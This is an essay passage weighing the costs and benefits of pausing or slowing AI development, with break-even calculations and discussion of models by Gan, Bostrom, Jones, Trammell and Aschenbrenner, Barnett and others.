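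Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%. A race between the two countries then has a 28% chance of catastrophe, so the threat to restart is believable from the start, but a joint pause is worth less. The agreement lasts about three days (until month 0.1). Halving the price of monitoring extends it to month 5.3. For the agreement to hold in this model, governments must fear a race enough to pay for inspections but still be willing to resume one.

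The large benefits of pausing depend on a guess about how productive safety research is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) set this productivity so that a twelve-month pause under certain conditions would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's example figure for strict regulation. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. The benefits also depend on the length of the takeoff. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 26% risk instead of 7%, although the agreement fails at nearly the same date.

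The game also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits all 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader but then has nothing left to copy, and at the same level of capability its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's. The leader restarts and still finishes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. The limit of 18.9 months therefore applies only if the follower could use its temporary lead to do lasting damage, for example through cyberattacks.

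Finally, the model leaves out most of the losses a pause would cause. Its risk figures keep falling as the pause gets longer, from 2.3% at 36 months to 1.5% at 48, but it doesn't weigh them against any losses from delay, so it can't show when to stop. In the game, pausing even has a lower cost than advancing, and this difference accounts for 0.6 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating. The game doesn't count delayed medical advances or economic growth. If these raised the cost of a pause from 0.2 to 0.45, the response window would have to be slightly longer than twelve months on the first day, and the agreement could not begin.

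## What delay would cost

Deaths may be the largest loss that Gan's model leaves out. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population, mostly from disease and ageing. If a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, each year of delay would lead to preventable deaths on that scale.

### A break-even for each year of delay

Suppose a superintelligence that goes well prevents all deaths, and one that goes badly kills everyone. If it is delayed by a year, 0.75% of the people now living will die in the meantime. For the people now living as a group, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The threshold is lower when the risk remaining after the delay is high, because someone who dies during the delay might have been killed by the AI afterwards anyway. If the remaining risk is 20%,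 the threshold is 0.6 points.

To be justified, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by roughly seven percentage points. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk differ by 38 points between Plan D and Plan A, so on his estimates the delay would easily be justified, even if only half of all takeovers led to extinction. Someone who puts the total risk at 3% could not justify the delay this way, because it could cut the risk by three points at most.

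The threshold also depends on what superintelligence would achieve and on whose interests count:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed for a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence prevents all deaths | 0.75 points |
| It prevents a third of deaths | 0.25 points |
| It prevents all deaths, and nine future people count for each person now alive | 0.075 points |
| As in the row above, and it also ends a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.175 points |

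Counting future generations lowers the threshold because they lose little from a year's delay and everything from extinction. The nine-to-one ratio is arbitrary, and the real one could be vastly higher. But other dangers limit how low the threshold can go. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses 0.1% a year for the present risk that human activity causes extinction or something equally bad. If superintelligence would end that risk, a year's delay has to reduce AI risk by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people we count.

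Slow clinical trials would not change the threshold much. They would postpone the cures, but a delay would postpone the trials too.

How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly safety research reaches diminishing returns. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of work removes a tenth of what remains. The first year cuts the risk by 2 points and the tenth by 0.77, but the eleventh cuts it by only 0.70, which is too little to justify waiting, so the best delay is ten years. If each year removes half of the remaining risk, the best delay is four years, which brings the risk down to 1.25%. If each year removes only a hundredth, the first year cuts the risk by just 0.2 points and no delay is worthwhile.

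### Bostrom's case for a short delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom works through many versions of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks building superintelligence should be compared to risky surgery for a heart patient who will die without it, not to Russian roulette. The patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but will die if the wait is too long.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years of life. Under these assumptions, launching now increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

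*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times it calculates, before any adjustment for people's impatience or quality of life.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
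| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Many of these delays are short because Bostrom assumes a high death rate. To match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, he gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. About 0.75% of people actually die each year, because most people are not old. With 0.75% in his formula, the best delay for an initial risk of 20% and yearly progress of 10% is about eleven years instead of eight months. The people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the right answer lies between the two, but for a delay of only a few years, 0.75% is much closer to the actual rate.

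Other adjustments can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If people care 3% less about each later year, the best delay for an initial risk of 50% with 1% yearly progress is 29 years instead of zero. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay returns to zero.

Bostrom advises moving quickly until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then slowing down ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its help. In one version of his model, they remove risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% for five years after that. The best pause once they have the system is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

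The "slow to berth" half fits both a late pause under an agreement and Plan C, in which a leading company spends its lead on safety. The "swift to harbor" half is harder to defend because, in Bostrom's model, the only harm from going faster is less time for safety research. The model leaves out war, theft and careless rivals, the main reasons to fear a race.

If medicine improved before superintelligence arrived, fewer people would die during a pause. If the death rate had already fallen to that of a healthy twenty-year-old, the best pause at an initial risk of 50% would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. Advocates of Plan A hope that expert-level AI will find cures during the pause. Bostrom doubts that such AI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need trials and then years to reach most of the world.

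The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, and should accept a year's delay for a very small gain in safety. Someone with a 10% chance of dying would need the delay to cut the risk from AI by about ten percentage points. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include many of the old, sick and poor, would favour an earlier launch.

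He considers only people alive today, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In 2003 he argued that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless treats the new paper as a defence of acceleration, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears the race will kill him before he is 65. Someone who cares only about people now living can therefore still want to slow down, if they think the risk is high and that delay would reduce it.

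### How much risk economic growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at $250,000, about six times what that person consumes in a year. Using AI for the first year is then worthwhile only if the risk is below about 1.7%, or 10% divided by six.

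As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using AI. The timing depends heavily on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls. If the yearly risk of death from AI is 1% and doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, they should use AI for 40 years and accept a total risk of about 33%. If doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

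In a second model, people take the whole risk at once. AI then raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and may also halve the death rate, which would raise the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk people should accept.

| Value of another dollar after consumption doubles | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| About a half | 35% | 57% |
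| A quarter | 4.9% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9% only to 7.1%, because money can make people only so much better off. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on people living longer. Slowdown advocates who promise large dividends are offering the less valuable part of what superintelligence might bring, unless their slower path also delivers the medical advances that lengthen lives.

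Caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk in the column where AI brings only growth, since more is at stake, but it can raise the acceptable risk above 90% in the column where AI also lengthens lives. One reason is that Jones holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

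These limits don't show that anyone should take such risks now, because the model compares using AI with never using it. Jones notes that waiting may be better if safety research can lower the risk. Houlden (2024) extends the model to pauses in *'The AI Dilemma'*. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing is best in some cases. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) is an earlier model of the choice between waiting and launching. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that people who care only about their own survival should gamble more, so better safety methods might tempt them to launch sooner without making the world safer.

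### Whether faster growth makes the world safer

Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who wrote "Situational Awareness", question whether growth and safety conflict at all. They start from the danger of existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons. If a stage of technology carries a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a society that takes fifty years to develop something safer faces a total risk of about 5%, and one that takes twenty-five years faces about half that. A society that stayed at that stage forever would almost certainly go extinct eventually.

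Wealth should also make people more careful. As consumption rises, giving some of it up matters less to them, and they have a better future to protect. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

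The result is much weaker if the danger comes from developing new technology instead of living with it. Doubling the speed of development halves the time it takes. If the risk per year also doubles, the total risk stays the same, but if the risk per year quadruples, the total risk doubles. A careful government could respond to faster development with stricter rules, making speed more likely to reduce the total risk.

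In the abstract of a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may easily be high. But there can be a finite safest speed, beyond which faster growth adds more danger than it removes, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

The argument works against stopping all technology forever, but it gives little support to an AI race. Most of the danger feared from superintelligence comes from building it, and speed may not reduce that kind of risk. In the model, all technologies also speed up together, whereas an agreement would slow only AI and leave people free to improve others, such as vaccines. Growth makes the world safer in the model largely because governments regulate more strictly as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper is not an argument against regulating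 risky technologies, and that bad enough policy could reverse the result. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version of the paper, argues that equally reasonable assumptions can easily overturn its conclusions.

Even taken at face value, the gain is small. If ten extra years at the present level of technology reduce the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, a ten-year delay to AI would need to cut the risk from AI by only slightly more than that to leave humanity safer overall.

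### Barnett's case for counting the near term

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, defends acceleration by pointing to its benefits for people alive today, which he argues are the only effects anyone can predict. Experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, so he doesn't believe anyone can say what an AI policy will do over a billion years. He thinks people should judge AI by the same standard as war, since nobody would accept a ruinous war for its supposed benefits in the distant future.

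Barnett also rejects the usual reason for giving extinction overwhelming weight, which is that it would destroy the whole future. An AI that killed everyone would still exist, and could build its own civilisation and spread through space, whereas an asteroid might leave the Earth without intelligent life for good. The AI's takeover would be a disaster for eight billion people, but in his view the future would not be lost. He therefore compares the lives AI might take with the lives it might save.

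He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both answers match the break-even calculation, in which a one-year delay must cut the risk by less than one point to be worthwhile and a ten-year delay by about seven. He therefore disagrees with advocates of a slowdown mostly about facts. He thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, because aircraft, cars and anaesthetics became safer as people used them and fixed the faults they found.

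One reply is that his argument about prediction also applies to the benefits. If superintelligence arrives around 2030, a takeover would happen soon, and a cure for ageing is at least as hard to forecast. Someone who rejects guesses about the next billion years would still have to weigh the chance of a takeover against the chance of a cure over the next twenty. The comparison with aircraft also assumes that people survive the first serious failure and can learn from it, an assumption that those who fear superintelligence reject.

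One reader agreed with Barnett that societies learn by using technology, but pointed out that they learn less easily when it changes very fast. Barnett's argument may therefore favour a steady pace over the fastest one. Another reader suggested speeding up specialised systems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, while slowing general ones. Barnett answered that better tools for biology would not be enough to cure ageing, because medicine also depends on factories, equipment and the rest of the economy. He expects general-purpose agents to matter much more, and thinks that what makes them useful also makes them dangerous. If he is right, the exemptions for medical AI in a treaty like MIRI's would preserve only some of the benefits lost in a halt.

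### Markets and other dangers

A halt could also cause a financial crisis. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank thought share prices still looked high on some measures and depended on AI producing the profits investors expected. An agreement that stopped developers from building stronger models would remove some of those profits, so shares could fall sharply and some borrowers might be unable to repay their debts.

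The size of the loss would depend on the agreement. A halt would remove much of the reason to build data centres, while chipmakers and builders might gain from Plan A. Even without an agreement, investors could lose much of their money if AI earned less than they hoped.

Even a very large loss of wealth is small next to the value of a modest cut in the risk of extinction. Jones cites a value of about $10 million for an American life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States. If, for illustration, a halt destroyed $10 trillion of wealth, it would have to cut the risk by about 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile for Americans.

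A crash could also do harm that this comparison leaves out. Bostrom worries that a pause could cause a recession, which would lead people to see the world as a fight over limited resources and increase conflict. A government facing mass layoffs might also abandon the agreement, just when a lot of idle compute was available for a race.

Other dangers would continue during a delay, including war and biological weapons designed with the help of existing AI. If the risk of extinction from such dangers were 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point. Almost all of that risk comes from human activity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes, such as asteroids, contribute less than one chance in 870,000 a year. A halt would leave people with today's AI to help them face these dangers, while a slowdown would give them better systems. But better systems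 could also help attackers, and Bostrom thinks a sudden change in death rates around the arrival of such AI would more likely be a rise than a fall.

Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes two other possible harms. If governments paused too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause later when it mattered. If governments exempted national security from the pause, AI work might move into the military, where outsiders would see less of it.

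A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to go in a little later. The people in charge of an international ban might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and no country would be free to go ahead without them. In that case, everyone who would have lived to see superintelligence would lose all of its benefits.

### If superintelligence is not near

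All these calculations assume superintelligence could arrive soon. Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts this, as do Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". If they are right, a delay would not lead to 60 million avoidable deaths a year, because there would be no superintelligence to prevent them. The loss would be the ordinary gains from better AI, such as faster software development and more accurate diagnosis. But there would also be no takeover to prevent, so even a modest loss would be too much, and MIRI's low ceiling on training runs would look especially wasteful.

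Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out an updated position in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how soon AI affects society. They therefore want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

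The events of 2026 fit parts of this view. AI systems have made major progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, while Epoch's tests found much weaker results on research that needs judgement. But AI research includes many tasks with measurable results, and a system that improved quickly on those might then catch up on research that needs judgement. Resilience would help against hackers and engineered diseases whether or not superintelligence is near, but it would help much less against a system that could outthink everyone defending against it.

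Advocates of a slowdown reply that growth would still be very fast by ordinary standards. Plan A, for example, projects growth of about 50% in 2032. This doesn't answer the sceptics, who doubt that AI could transform the economy so quickly. They could fairly object that a slowdown might bring the inspections and research limits without the rapid growth.

If the sceptics are right that organisations take many years to make good use of a new model, a limit on the strongest models would sacrifice little at first, because people would still be learning to use the ones they have. And if progress stayed well below a ceiling set at the level of top human experts, the ceiling itself would not slow it. Plan A would still impose the burdens of monitoring chips and restricting research from the start.
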